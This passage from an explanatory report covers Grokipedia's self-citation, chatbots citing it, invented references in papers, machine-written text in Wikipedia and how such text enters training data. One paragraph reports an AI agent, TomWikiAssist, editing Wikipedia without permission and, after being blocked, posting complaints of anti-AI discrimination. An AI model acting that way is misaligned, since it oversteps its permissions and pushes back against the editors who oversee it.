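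The scandal was real, and the sentence may well be accurate, but the footnote gives a reader no independent evidence because the chatbot and the encyclopedia's author are versions of the same model. *What did Elon change?* suggests calling this "LLM auto-citogenesis". A user can start it by asking a leading question and sharing the answer.

By September 2026 Grokipedia was citing itself. *Epistemic Substitution* found 269 citations of grokipedia.com in 29 of the 1,000 articles it examined, including those on Iran and Israel. That is about one citation in a thousand, roughly a hundred times the rate at which the first release cited Wikipedia and its sister sites, though the samples differ. The researchers found no such citations in 69 articles saved in November 2025, but at the September rate only about two of those articles would have had any, so this doesn't establish that self-citation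 is new.

In these cases the claim passes from one product of Musk's company to another, whereas the coati's nickname passed through newspapers that had no connection with Wikipedia. The equivalent for an AI encyclopedia would be an outside publication repeating something Grok made up, and an entry then citing that publication. Journalists and researchers have documented several of these steps in separate cases. The entry on Feist cited an article that didn't support its claim, ChatGPT repeated Grokipedia's mistakes about Richard Evans, and Grok has used chatbot output as a source. These cases make the full sequence plausible, but showing that it has happened would require tracing a single claim through every step.

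Researchers could look for citation laundering by comparing the copy of Grokipedia from its first week, in October 2025, with the current version. They would search for claims that had no valid source then and now cite an article written later. They would then have to find out where the article's author got the claim, which might require asking the author.

### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

The Guardian's tests of GPT-5.2 in January 2026 are the best-known evidence of the second step. According to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, the questions that led the model to use Grokipedia as a source included ones about the salaries of Iran's Basij paramilitary force and the biography of Evans, who had been an expert witness against the Holocaust denier David Irving in a libel trial. DigiBanglaTech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI’s Grokipedia in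 Responses* adds that the Guardian had already refuted the claims about Evans that ChatGPT repeated.

Anthropic's Claude had cited Grokipedia too, as heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* also reported. News sites in several countries carried the story, but their reports are mostly based on one small test by the Guardian.

OpenAI defended the breadth of ChatGPT's sources, and heise online also sees nothing wrong in principle with using a wide range, including Grokipedia. A second source can expose an error in the first, but only if its author did some independent research. If an answer cites Wikipedia, a Grokipedia entry adapted from it and a blog post based on either, the last two don't independently support what Wikipedia says.

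*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) gives the largest count, using a database of AI prompts and answers kept by Law's employer, Ahrefs. By 3 March 2026 the database contained 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Ahrefs collected the prompts itself, so the totals don't show how many people saw these answers.

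Grokipedia gets many AI citations for a site with so little search traffic. Law estimates that search engines sent Wikipedia 1,615 times as many page views as Grokipedia. Relative to this traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often. However, his rate of 0.48 citations per Grokipedia page is too high, because Ahrefs counted only 737,930 pages when the site already had over 5.6 million articles.

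Google demoted Grokipedia in February, shortly before this count. Stan Ventures (2026), a search-marketing company, reported that by April Grokipedia ranked in the top three for 7,103 searches, down from a peak of 25,172. Citations in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's results, fell almost in parallel, which makes sense because Google builds the summaries largely from pages that rank well. Stan Ventures also reports that ChatGPT had stopped citing the site before its rankings finished falling. ChatGPT was still among the top two in Law's figures from early March, so those figures may include older answers.

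Five months later, DiResta and Robertson were still using the March total, which is a poor guide to the present because it predates the halt in updates and the release of version 0.3. Their traffic figures are newer. Similarweb, a web-traffic firm, estimated that the whole site had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Grokipedia's own counter recorded over 83 million views of Barack Obama's entry since the launch, though automated programs may account for many of them. DiResta and Robertson warn that outdated information from a frozen entry can appear in answers elsewhere, and that people with inaccurate biographies had nobody to appeal to during the halt.

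### How well assistants choose sources

Citation counts don't show whether chatbots generally prefer good sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested the quality of their sources using 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, covering health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. The researchers asked four assistants about each claim in six ways, three as someone checking it and three as someone who believed it. They rated the cited websites using the Media Bias/Fact Check database and their own lists. Another model, Llama 3.3, judged whether the cited pages supported the statements in each answer.

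| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Chats citing a disinformation site | Statements the cited pages support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% |

The ratings don't cover every site, and sites with middling scores count as neither credible nor non-credible. Only 2% of GPT-5's sources were non-credible, but it cited a disinformation site in 15% of chats because it averaged 20 sources per chat, compared with six for Perplexity. Grokipedia's long reference lists likewise make an article more likely to cite at least one such site.

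Between 14% and 26% of the statements lacked support in the pages the assistants cited. Some of these pages may have contained the evidence, since Llama was given only five short passages for each statement. A well-supported answer can also be wrong. When Qwen Chat cited at least one non-credible source, about 60% of the factual statements in its answer rested on such sources.

GPT-4o cited a slightly higher share of non-credible sources when the user seemed to believe the claim, 2.7% against 1.8%, but the margins of error overlap. GPT-5 did better when it used extra reasoning, with 85.8% of its sources credible, but it did this in only 58 of 600 chats, and those 58 may have involved different kinds of questions.

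These tests took place in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI has released several models since. They also used well-known falsehoods, for which the assistants could find fact-checks, and over a quarter of GPT-4o's citations were to fact-checking sites. Vykopal and colleagues found that answers about local claims relied on credible sources less often. The Guardian's queries about Iranian foundations are probably more like the local claims than the claims about vaccines or the climate, so the averages may be too favourable for the subjects on which chatbots cited Grokipedia.

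### Invented references in research papers

A laundered claim usually starts with a source that exists, but language models can also invent one. The best measurements of this come from scholarship, because a reference to a paper is easy to look up. Nature (2026) describes a reference, apparently produced by someone's AI tool, to a work by the researcher Guillaume Cabanac. The work's title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference listed Nature as the journal, and its identifier didn't lead to the preprint.

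Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for such references among the 111 million in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. They compared the cited titles with two large databases, used a model to remove references to non-academic works, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some real references always fail this test because of misprints or obscure publishers, so the researchers used the stable failure rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline. They attributed only the later increase to language models. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend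 continued from August to December.

Most of the affected papers had a few invented references among many genuine ones, which suggests that their authors accepted a chatbot's list without checking every item. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports invented references in the peer-reviewed proceedings of top conferences as well, using a strict definition that ignores minor errors.

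Once several papers cite the same invented work, Google Scholar may give it its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. An author who looks up a suspicious reference may find the entry and conclude that the work exists. The study has the same weakness, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as genuine if Google Scholar showed that multiple papers had cited it. They therefore probably missed the most widely cited invented works.

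Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes how claims from a paper with fabricated references can spread. A researcher may rely on the paper, a review article may repeat its claims, and later reviews may repeat that review, until the claims look like the consensus of a field. Tay doesn't measure how often this happens.

Invented references may be easier to prevent than other hallucinations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and checked 69,557 citations. None of the models gave formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any, so the invented references came from requests to cite. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models independently gave the same reference. Agreement may become a weaker test if future models learn the same invented titles from published papers.

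Looking up titles also can't catch a real source that doesn't support the claim beside it. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than invented sources and much harder to detect. They think invented sources are easiest to find in science, since no index of published works covers the claims in a government report or a newspaper.

### Wikipedia's ban on Grokipedia

Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia, which means Wikipedia articles should almost never cite it. They gave three reasons: its claims are hard to verify, it contains copyrighted material, and citing it would create circular sourcing. Circular sourcing would be a problem even if every Grokipedia entry were accurate, because a Wikipedia article that cited an entry adapted from that same article would be citing an older version of itself.

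The ban blocks the most direct route back into Wikipedia, but it doesn't cover the other websites that link to Grokipedia. There were about 8,000 of these by March 2026, according to Law, and some may have repeated Grokipedia's claims. An editor who finds the claim about the 1931 flood in a newspaper will see a source that Wikipedia accepts, and a writer who got the claim from a chatbot may not know that it came from Grokipedia.

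## Machine-written text inside Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors can bar citations of Grokipedia, but keeping machine-written text out of their own articles is harder. This text also matters more for training later models than anything on Grokipedia, because nearly every training set contains Wikipedia. Some of the text comes from bots that fill in templates from databases. Volunteers add more by machine-translating articles from one language edition and publishing them in another. Since late 2022, people have also pasted in passages and whole articles from chatbots.

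### Bot-written editions

The second-largest Wikipedia is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. In November 2026 it had 6.1 million articles and 245 active users, or one for every 25,000 articles. Bots, mainly Lsjbot, created nearly all of the articles. Lsjbot's developer, Sverker Johansson, also ran it on the Swedish and Waray editions. The edition in Waray, another Philippine language, has 1.27 million articles and 80 active users. By 2014 Lsjbot had created 2.7 million articles.

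Lsjbot fills its templates with records about species, rivers, dams and mountains. The text can be perfectly grammatical, since a speaker has to check each sentence pattern only once, but it is very repetitive. A model trained on the Cebuano Wikipedia would repeatedly encounter the same few statements about dams and beetles, with hardly any argument or storytelling. The edition's article count therefore greatly overstates how much Cebuano a model can learn from it.

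### Machine translation in small editions

Writing a template requires knowing the language, but a translation program lets people publish in a language they can't read. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic Wikipedia and now teaches Greenlandic in Denmark, found that people who didn't speak the language had published virtually every article. A growing number of articles appeared to come straight from translation programs, and one gave Canada's population as 41. In 2025 Wehr asked Wikipedia's language committee to close the edition, and it agreed.

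That year, volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are estimates, not counts from a sample. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), an audit of Wikipedia as training data, cites earlier findings that some small editions contain machine-translated text that native speakers can't understand.

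A Wikipedia edition full of faulty machine translation could make the next translation program worse. Greenlandic builds long words out of many parts, and a program trained on little Greenlandic text may join the parts wrongly. Suppose volunteers use such a program to publish a million words of faulty Greenlandic on Wikipedia. A developer who wants a model to cover the language finds few other large collections of text, and uses the edition because Wikipedia has a reputation for quality. The next model learns the malformed words as ordinary vocabulary. Volunteers who translate with that model then publish the same mistakes and some new ones.

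Small languages are more exposed to faulty text because there is so little other text. If a training set held a million faulty words of Greenlandic and two million words by Greenlandic speakers, a third of its Greenlandic would be faulty. A million faulty words of English would be less than a millionth of a training set with several trillion words.

Researchers have measured parts of this cycle. On the wider web, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that the more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were, which suggests that machines had produced them. Such translations dominated the translated text in languages with little online writing. Developers train on small Wikipedias, which *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* describes as a staple of multilingual models. There is also evidence that poor text harms models. In 2020 Alabi and colleagues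 found that representations of Yorùbá and Twi words were better when learned from curated text than from large public collections. But the large collections had many kinds of noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of machine translation.

The last step, in which a translation program gets worse because an earlier one filled the encyclopedia, is still an inference. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, has warned about badly run editions for years and finds it "hard to imagine it will not have consequences". Researchers could test this by training two translation systems that differ only in whether they use the edition's text, then asking speakers to compare the output. Automatic tests might miss the damage because some take their reference translations from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) simulated this problem and warns that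 the target language in such tests may gradually drift towards the style of language models.

The cycle is avoidable. Developers can leave a bad edition out of their training data, and a translation program that learned the language from better sources could improve on the old articles. Some people defend rough translations as better than no article, but that defence is weaker now that readers can translate the English article themselves and at least know where the text came from.

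Translation can also carry chatbot text from one edition to another, much as BaiduWiki carries Baidu Baike's omissions into other languages. If a model writes an article in French and a volunteer translates it into Italian, the Italian editors may not know that a machine wrote the original.

### Estimates for English Wikipedia

The best-known estimate of chatbot text in English Wikipedia dates from 2024. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors on 2,909 articles created that August. One was GPTZero, a commercial product whose workings are secret. The other, Binoculars, relies on the tendency of model-written text to be easier for a language model to predict. It calculates

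score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The top of the fraction measures how unlikely the article's words are under one model. The bottom measures how unlikely a second model's predictions for the same points are under the first model. Dividing by the bottom figure adjusts for subjects that are hard to predict whoever writes about them. A low score counts as a sign that AI wrote the text.

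An article counted as AI-written if its score fell below a cut-off, or above it in GPTZero's case. The researchers set each cut-off to flag about 1% of 2,965 articles from before March 2022. Few people wrote with language models then, so these articles were almost certainly human work and the 1% is a false positive rate. At that setting, GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%. Subtracting the expected false positives leaves 4.36%.

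This is a lower bound because it assumes that the detector catches every AI-written article. If p is the true share of such articles, s the proportion of them that the detector catches, f the false positive rate and q the share it flags, then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f, so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The detector flagged 5.36% of the articles. Assuming it wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles, 4.4% of the articles are machine-written if it catches every machine-written one, and 8.9% if it catches half. Brooks and colleagues didn't estimate what share it catches, because they would have had to guess which models people used, what they asked for and how much they rewrote the output.

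The two detectors flagged the same new articles far more often than chance would explain. Binoculars flagged 96, and 45 of these were also among GPTZero's 156. If the two had flagged articles independently, only about five would have overlapped. Among the old articles, one detector flagged 39 and the other 31, with no overlap. Both counts are slightly above the intended 1%, so the lower bound should perhaps be nearer 4%.

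When the researchers read the 45 articles, they found eight that promoted businesses, websites or other organisations. One described a British estate that was for sale at the time, and a link in its references was labelled "fictional". Another eight pushed a political view, including five by a single user about episodes in Albanian history. But some of the flagged articles had a clear structure and good citations, apparently because people who knew about fungi or snakes had used a model to help write them.

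That was over two years ago, and both the models and Wikipedia's rules have changed since. In May 2026, *TSM-Bench*, a test of AI detectors on real Wikipedia editing tasks, still cited the 2024 estimate of roughly 5%. Newer figures cover only parts of the encyclopedia. The most useful come from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit. It brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). It ran the 3,078 new articles its participants had created since 2022 through the detector Pangram, which flagged 178 (5.8%).

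Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reported that by mid-2026, Pangram was flagging just above 10% of the content that the organisation's students added each term. The share had peaked in spring 2025 and fell after Wiki Education began training students about chatbots that autumn. The 10% figure can't be generalised to Wikipedia as a whole. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises, and staff remove any that reaches a live article. Other new editors get no such training or checks, so their share could be higher or lower.

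Pangram's false positive rate seems to be low. It flagged no student work from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). The strength of this evidence depends on how many of these older texts Pangram checked. If it produced no false positives in n texts, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so 600 texts would rule out only rates above about 0.5%. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

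*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* used a different method and found an influence of only about 1% in certain categories. Estimates for new articles should be higher than those for the whole encyclopedia, since most of English Wikipedia's seven million articles are older than ChatGPT. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% among the best-connected sites, a group that includes Wikimedia's. Their model corrects for both missed AI text and false alarms, and applying it to Wikipedia alone would give a much better estimate than any existing one.

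### Clean-up and deletion

In 2023 volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair machine-written text. Stock phrases were a useful clue at first, but the project now spends much of its time on citations. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes the project's example of an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited real German and French sources, but neither was relevant and the French one was about a different organism, so a volunteer who only checked that the sources existed would have missed the problem.

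Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, says that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". This is partly because someone who starts from a chatbot's paragraph has to find support for each sentence afterwards, while someone who summarises a book already knows where each sentence came from.

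The clean-up guide tells volunteers to compare suspicious sentences with their sources and then look through the same editor's other recent additions. They can ask the editor about AI use, or take difficult cases to a public noticeboard. A high detector score alone doesn't justify fast deletion, because people sometimes write like chatbots. One instructor in Wiki Education's programme traced some of the flags on students' work to AI text already in the articles they were editing.

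Deleting an article normally takes a week of discussion, far longer than generating one. In August 2025 editors therefore let administrators immediately delete unreviewed pages that are obviously machine-written, as heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains. The typical signs are a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user and references to works that don't exist. Administrators can catch careless users this way, but someone who removes those signs can still leave false claims in the text.

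### The rule of March 2026

Under a guideline of 24 November 2025, editors were not supposed to use language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline didn't cover additions to existing articles. On 20 March 2026, after months of debate, volunteers accepted a broader rule (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). It prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions.

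- Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
- They may use a model to translate an article from another edition if they know the other language well enough to confirm the translation. They also have to remove any hallucinations and check the original article's sources.

*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. The rule names no specific penalties. Under Wikipedia's existing guidelines, repeated misuse counts as disruptive editing and can lead to a suspension or a permanent ban (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Editors are supposed to consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's standards and the contributor's history, not just the writing style. A careful user could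 therefore break the rule unnoticed, though their text would probably do less harm.

Editors have enforced the ban on software as well as people. They blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission, and it then published posts complaining of discrimination against AI, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), published in October, states in its headline that the ban is meant to protect a "purely human-written corpus". The ban applies only to the English edition. Other editions set their own policies, which differ widely.

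### The case for AI assistance

The Korean edition shows that editors can benefit from a tool they control. In spring 2025 an editor there released WikiVault, which uses a language model mainly to translate articles from English and keeps links, citations and templates working. For *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten WikiVault users and analysed the site's editing records. Only 55 people, mostly experienced editors, used WikiVault in its first ten months, but their work with it accounted for 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of all added content. These articles were longer and attracted more readers than others.

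The editors could soon produce articles faster than the community could review them. They organised extra reviewing and eventually limited how much anyone could use WikiVault. The tool also brought over English Wikipedia's decisions about what to cover and how to describe it, so agreement between the two editions is now weaker evidence that a claim is right. Song and colleagues still see the experiment as a model for other communities. Its editors knew and trusted the developer, limited the tool's use, and could identify WikiVault edits because the software tagged each one.

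*Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (Bayer, 2026) reviews a proposal for tags that would record how much AI contributed to an edit on Wikipedia or its sister site for images. A similar system could work elsewhere. The tags could also help AI developers, but they would be in the edit history, so anyone who downloads only the current text of the articles won't get them. People who hide their use of AI would presumably leave the tag off, and a ban gives them a reason to hide it.

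How well editors can use AI seems to depend heavily on their experience. Earlier research by Zhou and colleagues, which Song and colleagues review, found that language models made complex editing tasks easier to start, but people still had to check and adapt the text. Experienced editors could do this using their knowledge of Wikipedia's standards. Newcomers had to make the same judgements before they had learned how, so the people who get the most help starting an edit may be the least able to complete it well.

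Several supporters of AI assistance want it used for tasks other than writing. When the developers of STORM, the Stanford research system, asked experienced Wikipedia editors about it, all of them thought it would help in preparing to write. Wiki Education recommends chatbots for finding sources, suggesting topics for an article to include and commenting on a person's draft. In June 2026, Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that hallucinations were still "very, very bad" despite newer models (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He wouldn't let AI edit directly, but thought that agents could alert editors to news on niche subjects that they would otherwise miss.

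Wikipedia may need help checking its text if its pool of volunteers shrinks. Human traffic to the site has fallen by 8%, according to InternetUA, a drop that Wales called significant but not catastrophic. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, points out that donations and new contributions depend heavily on visitors from other platforms, especially Google. Fewer visitors could mean fewer people to check a growing amount of text. One volunteer has already built an AI tool that looks for citations that don't support the claims beside them. Ellia Lebleu, who co-founded the clean-up project, says the tool still makes mistakes, so volunteers have to check its findings too.

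## How reference text gets into training data

Developers usually add Wikipedia to a training set from the complete copies that its operators publish. They are more likely to get a newer encyclopedia, such as Grokipedia, along with the rest of the web, through a pipeline of programs that collect web pages, discard most of them and set how often the rest appear in training.

Most AI companies keep their data pipelines secret. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) document an open one that produced 15 trillion tokens of English text. They tested each step by training small models with and without it. Their original release stops in 2024, before Grokipedia existed, but developers still use the methods. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) applies the same settings for removing duplicates to recent Turkish pages, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) trains on FineWeb's educational subset. We can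 therefore work out what would probably happen to a Grokipedia page, such as the entry that wrongly credits Bill Adair with another man's baseball career.

### Crawling and blocklists

FineWeb starts from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Search Engine Journal reports that the July 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, and that a Mozilla audit found 64% of the language models released between 2019 and 2023 had trained on Common Crawl in some form. Common Crawl says site owners can keep their pages out by disallowing its crawler, CCBot, in a file called robots.txt. The BBC does this, so the July crawl has only three records from bbc.com. When news sites block the crawler and encyclopedias don't, the archive has fewer original reports but just as many encyclopedia summaries of them.

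Common Crawl has a public index, so anyone can check whether it holds Grokipedia's pages. No published study seems to have reported the result, and no developer appears to have named Grokipedia in a list of training data. The crawls behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model whose developers published their data, end in December 2024, before Grokipedia launched. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) used crawls up to October 2025, so it could have included only Grokipedia's first few days.

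The next program removes pages by address. FineWeb's blocklist covers adult sites, so the Adair entry would pass. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) also blocked common high-quality sources, which developers often add separately. If a developer blocks Wikipedia for this reason but overlooks the sites that copied it, the copies stay in the crawl.

A developer who doesn't want Grokipedia can add its address to the list. FineWeb stores each page's address and crawl date beside the text, so anyone can also remove the site later. Text that another website has copied from Grokipedia is much harder to find.

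### Text extraction and simple rules

A web page contains menus, buttons and notices as well as an article. FineWeb uses a program called trafilatura to extract the main text. Grokipedia's pages have a simple, static structure, as *What did Elon change?* notes, so extraction should work well on them. The extracted text would include the false baseball career but might leave out the "fact-checked by Grok" label and the log of edits, because trafilatura tries to drop anything outside the article. Without the label and the log, a developer would find little in the text to show that a machine wrote it.

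FineWeb then applies rules about the shape of the text. It keeps a page if a language detector gives English a score of at least 0.65. Among other things, it drops a page if

- no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Ordinary encyclopedic paragraphs pass easily, though an entry that is mostly a table of film roles might not. The rules also drop any page that contains a curly bracket, a common sign of computer code, or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", so they would remove an encyclopedia's entry on lorem ipsum. They don't filter for accuracy, so an entry on a battle that never happened would pass.

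Rules like these remove most web documents. In *Olmo 3*, they cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The remaining documents are mostly continuous prose, which language models produce easily.

### Why quality classifiers favour encyclopedias

Many pipelines next use a classifier to estimate each page's quality. Several early pipelines directly favored text that resembled Wikipedia. According to Penedo and colleagues, GPT-3's developers used a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The developers of the CC-100 dataset kept paragraphs that a model trained on Wikipedia could easily predict. Grok adapted much of Grokipedia from Wikipedia, so Grokipedia's entries should score well on such tests.

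FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, uses a broader standard. Penedo and colleagues had the model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching, with an emphasis on school-level knowledge. They used 410,000 of these ratings to train a much smaller model, tested it on the other 50,000, and ran it over all of FineWeb. Pages that scored at least 3 made up 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb.

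The filter worked well for its purpose. A small model trained on the educational subset scored 37% on the MMLU exam, while one trained on the same amount of ordinary FineWeb text scored 33%. The first model also predicted Wikipedia's text better. The filter raised the share of pages about history, culture and politics, and lowered the share about entertainment, business and travel. So Grokipedia's entry on Albert Speer would probably pass, and its entry on the singer Feist might fail. The entry on Adair is hard to predict because it covers both journalism and minor-league baseball.

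A high score for educational value doesn't mean a page is accurate. Llama 3 rated how useful a page would be in a classroom without looking anything up, and a fluent page with a few wrong facts still reads like teaching material. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* includes factual accuracy among the qualities it scores, which might catch a wrong date for a world war. To catch the claim that Adair hit 20 home runs in a season, the scoring model would need to have learned about his life in training or search for the information.

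### Why a reworded copy survives duplicate removal

The web contains many copies of the same text, and developers remove many of them because training on repeated text is wasteful and makes a model more likely to memorise it. Duplicate removal probably discards much less than half of Grokipedia, although about half of the site's first entries were adapted from Wikipedia.

FineWeb looks for near-copies with a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long, so a program reduces each one to 112 numbers, calculated so that any given number matches between two documents with probability s. It sorts the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats the documents as duplicates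 if all eight match in at least one group. The chance of that is

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

For a pair with similarity s, one group matches completely with probability s⁸, so all 14 groups fail to match with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. Penedo and colleagues calculate that the method catches 77% of pairs with a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8% of pairs with a similarity of 0.85.

Light rewording lowers the similarity quickly, because every word belongs to five runs. Suppose Grok replaces every tenth word of a Wikipedia article. Half of the runs contain a replaced word, so for every 100 runs in each version, 50 are shared and the two versions together contain 150 distinct runs. The similarity is 50/150, or one third. The same calculation for lighter editing gives these results.

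| Words replaced, evenly spaced | Similarity | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| One in 50 | 0.82 | 96% |
| One in 20 | 0.60 | 21% |
| One in 10 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

Added text has a similar effect. If Grok copied a Wikipedia article word for word and then added the same amount of new text, the similarity would be 0.5 and the chance of removal about 5%. Grokipedia's entries are often several times as long as Wikipedia's, so many with long copied passages would not be removed.

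*Olmo 3* describes a stricter procedure that also looks for repeated text inside documents. It marks for removal any passage of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words, that appears more than once, but keeps at least one occurrence. This would remove some of the copied passages. The sentences that Grok changed or added, which are the most likely to contain new mistakes, would remain because they appear nowhere else.

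Duplicate removal may not keep the original. FineWeb randomly keeps one document from each group of near-copies. *Olmo 3* keeps the one with the latest crawl date. This is a sensible way to get a corrected version of a page, but it could also keep a recent copy instead of an older original. Developers who add Wikipedia separately will still have its original text.

FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each crawl. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing them across all 96 crawls, which left 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved their models. When they examined one crawl from 2013, the 10% of text they had kept was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many crawls. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models.

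Under that approach, a page that stays the same for months enters the dataset once for each crawl that collects it. Grokipedia's entries hardly changed between late April and late September 2026, so repeated crawls in that period would have collected the same text, including its errors.

### How much of a training set it could fill

Nobody seems to have published the average length of all Grokipedia's articles. If it is 5,000 tokens, six million articles contain

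6,000,000 × 5,000 = 30 billion tokens

or 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token training set. Measured lengths exist only for unusual groups of articles. The politicians' biographies that Vlahos and colleagues studied averaged 6,500 words in version 0.2, or about 8,700 tokens. Articles that long would bring the total to 52 billion tokens and the share to 0.35%.

The typical article is probably shorter. *What did Elon change?* reports that 12,522 citations were 0.03% of the first release's total, which implies roughly 42 million citations, or 47 per article. At the density that *Epistemic Substitution* later measured in a different sample, 21.8 per 1,000 words, the average article would have about 2,200 words, or 2,900 tokens. That makes the share about 0.1%. The estimate is crude, and most of today's articles are newer than the first release, but 0.1% to 0.4% is a reasonable range if a training set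 includes each article once.

Even the low figure is large compared with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia and Wikibooks text collected for *Olmo 3* contains 3.69 billion tokens in 6.67 million documents, an average of about 550 tokens per document. At 5,000 tokens per article, Grokipedia would hold eight times as much text.

Developers then decide how heavily to weight each source. *Olmo 3* includes 2.51 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, or 0.04% of the mix, because its developers judged that small sources do little at this stage and may be more useful later in training. *K2-V2* (2025) gives Wikipedia and a collection called "Wikipedia-Extended" about 0.9% each. Their combined share is more than 40 times that of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in *Olmo 3*, so developers evidently do not agree on how much reference text a model needs.

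Weighting can also increase the share of web pages that look like reference text. *Olmo 3* repeats its highest-quality pages but avoids using any category of text more than about four to seven times. If Grokipedia's 30 billion tokens appeared five times each, they would make up about 1% of the 15 trillion. Strict filtering has a similar effect. If every Grokipedia article passed the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the site would account for 2.3% of a 1.3-trillion-token set.

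Two other practices increase the weight of text that appears in several places. *K2-V2* treats duplicates as a sign of quality, so it keeps one copy of a web document but gives it a weight of 3 if there were a few duplicates, rising to 10 if there were over a thousand. *OPEN-1B* combines two web datasets without removing the overlap, so a page that passed both sets of filters can appear twice. Either practice would give more weight to an error that many sites have copied word for word.

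### Ready-made and rephrased text

A developer can get reference text without crawling the web. Triedman and Mantzarlis copied Grokipedia's first release, and their copy is on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, with the articles already separated from their web pages. The entries adapted from Wikipedia have a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial reuse (Fortune, 2025), while the rest fall under xAI's own terms. Courts haven't fully settled how far the licence or the terms bind a company that trains a model on the text.

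Developers also use models to generate encyclopedic text. An early example was Cosmopedia, which Hugging Face released in 2024. It had about 25 billion tokens of textbooks, articles and stories written by the open model Mixtral, close to the 30 billion this report assumes for Grokipedia. More recent projects often have a model rephrase existing web pages. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewriting Korean web pages with several kinds of prompt, including Wikipedia and question-and-answer prompts. A.X K1's successor, described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), also uses Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's web dataset, which includes rephrased pages.

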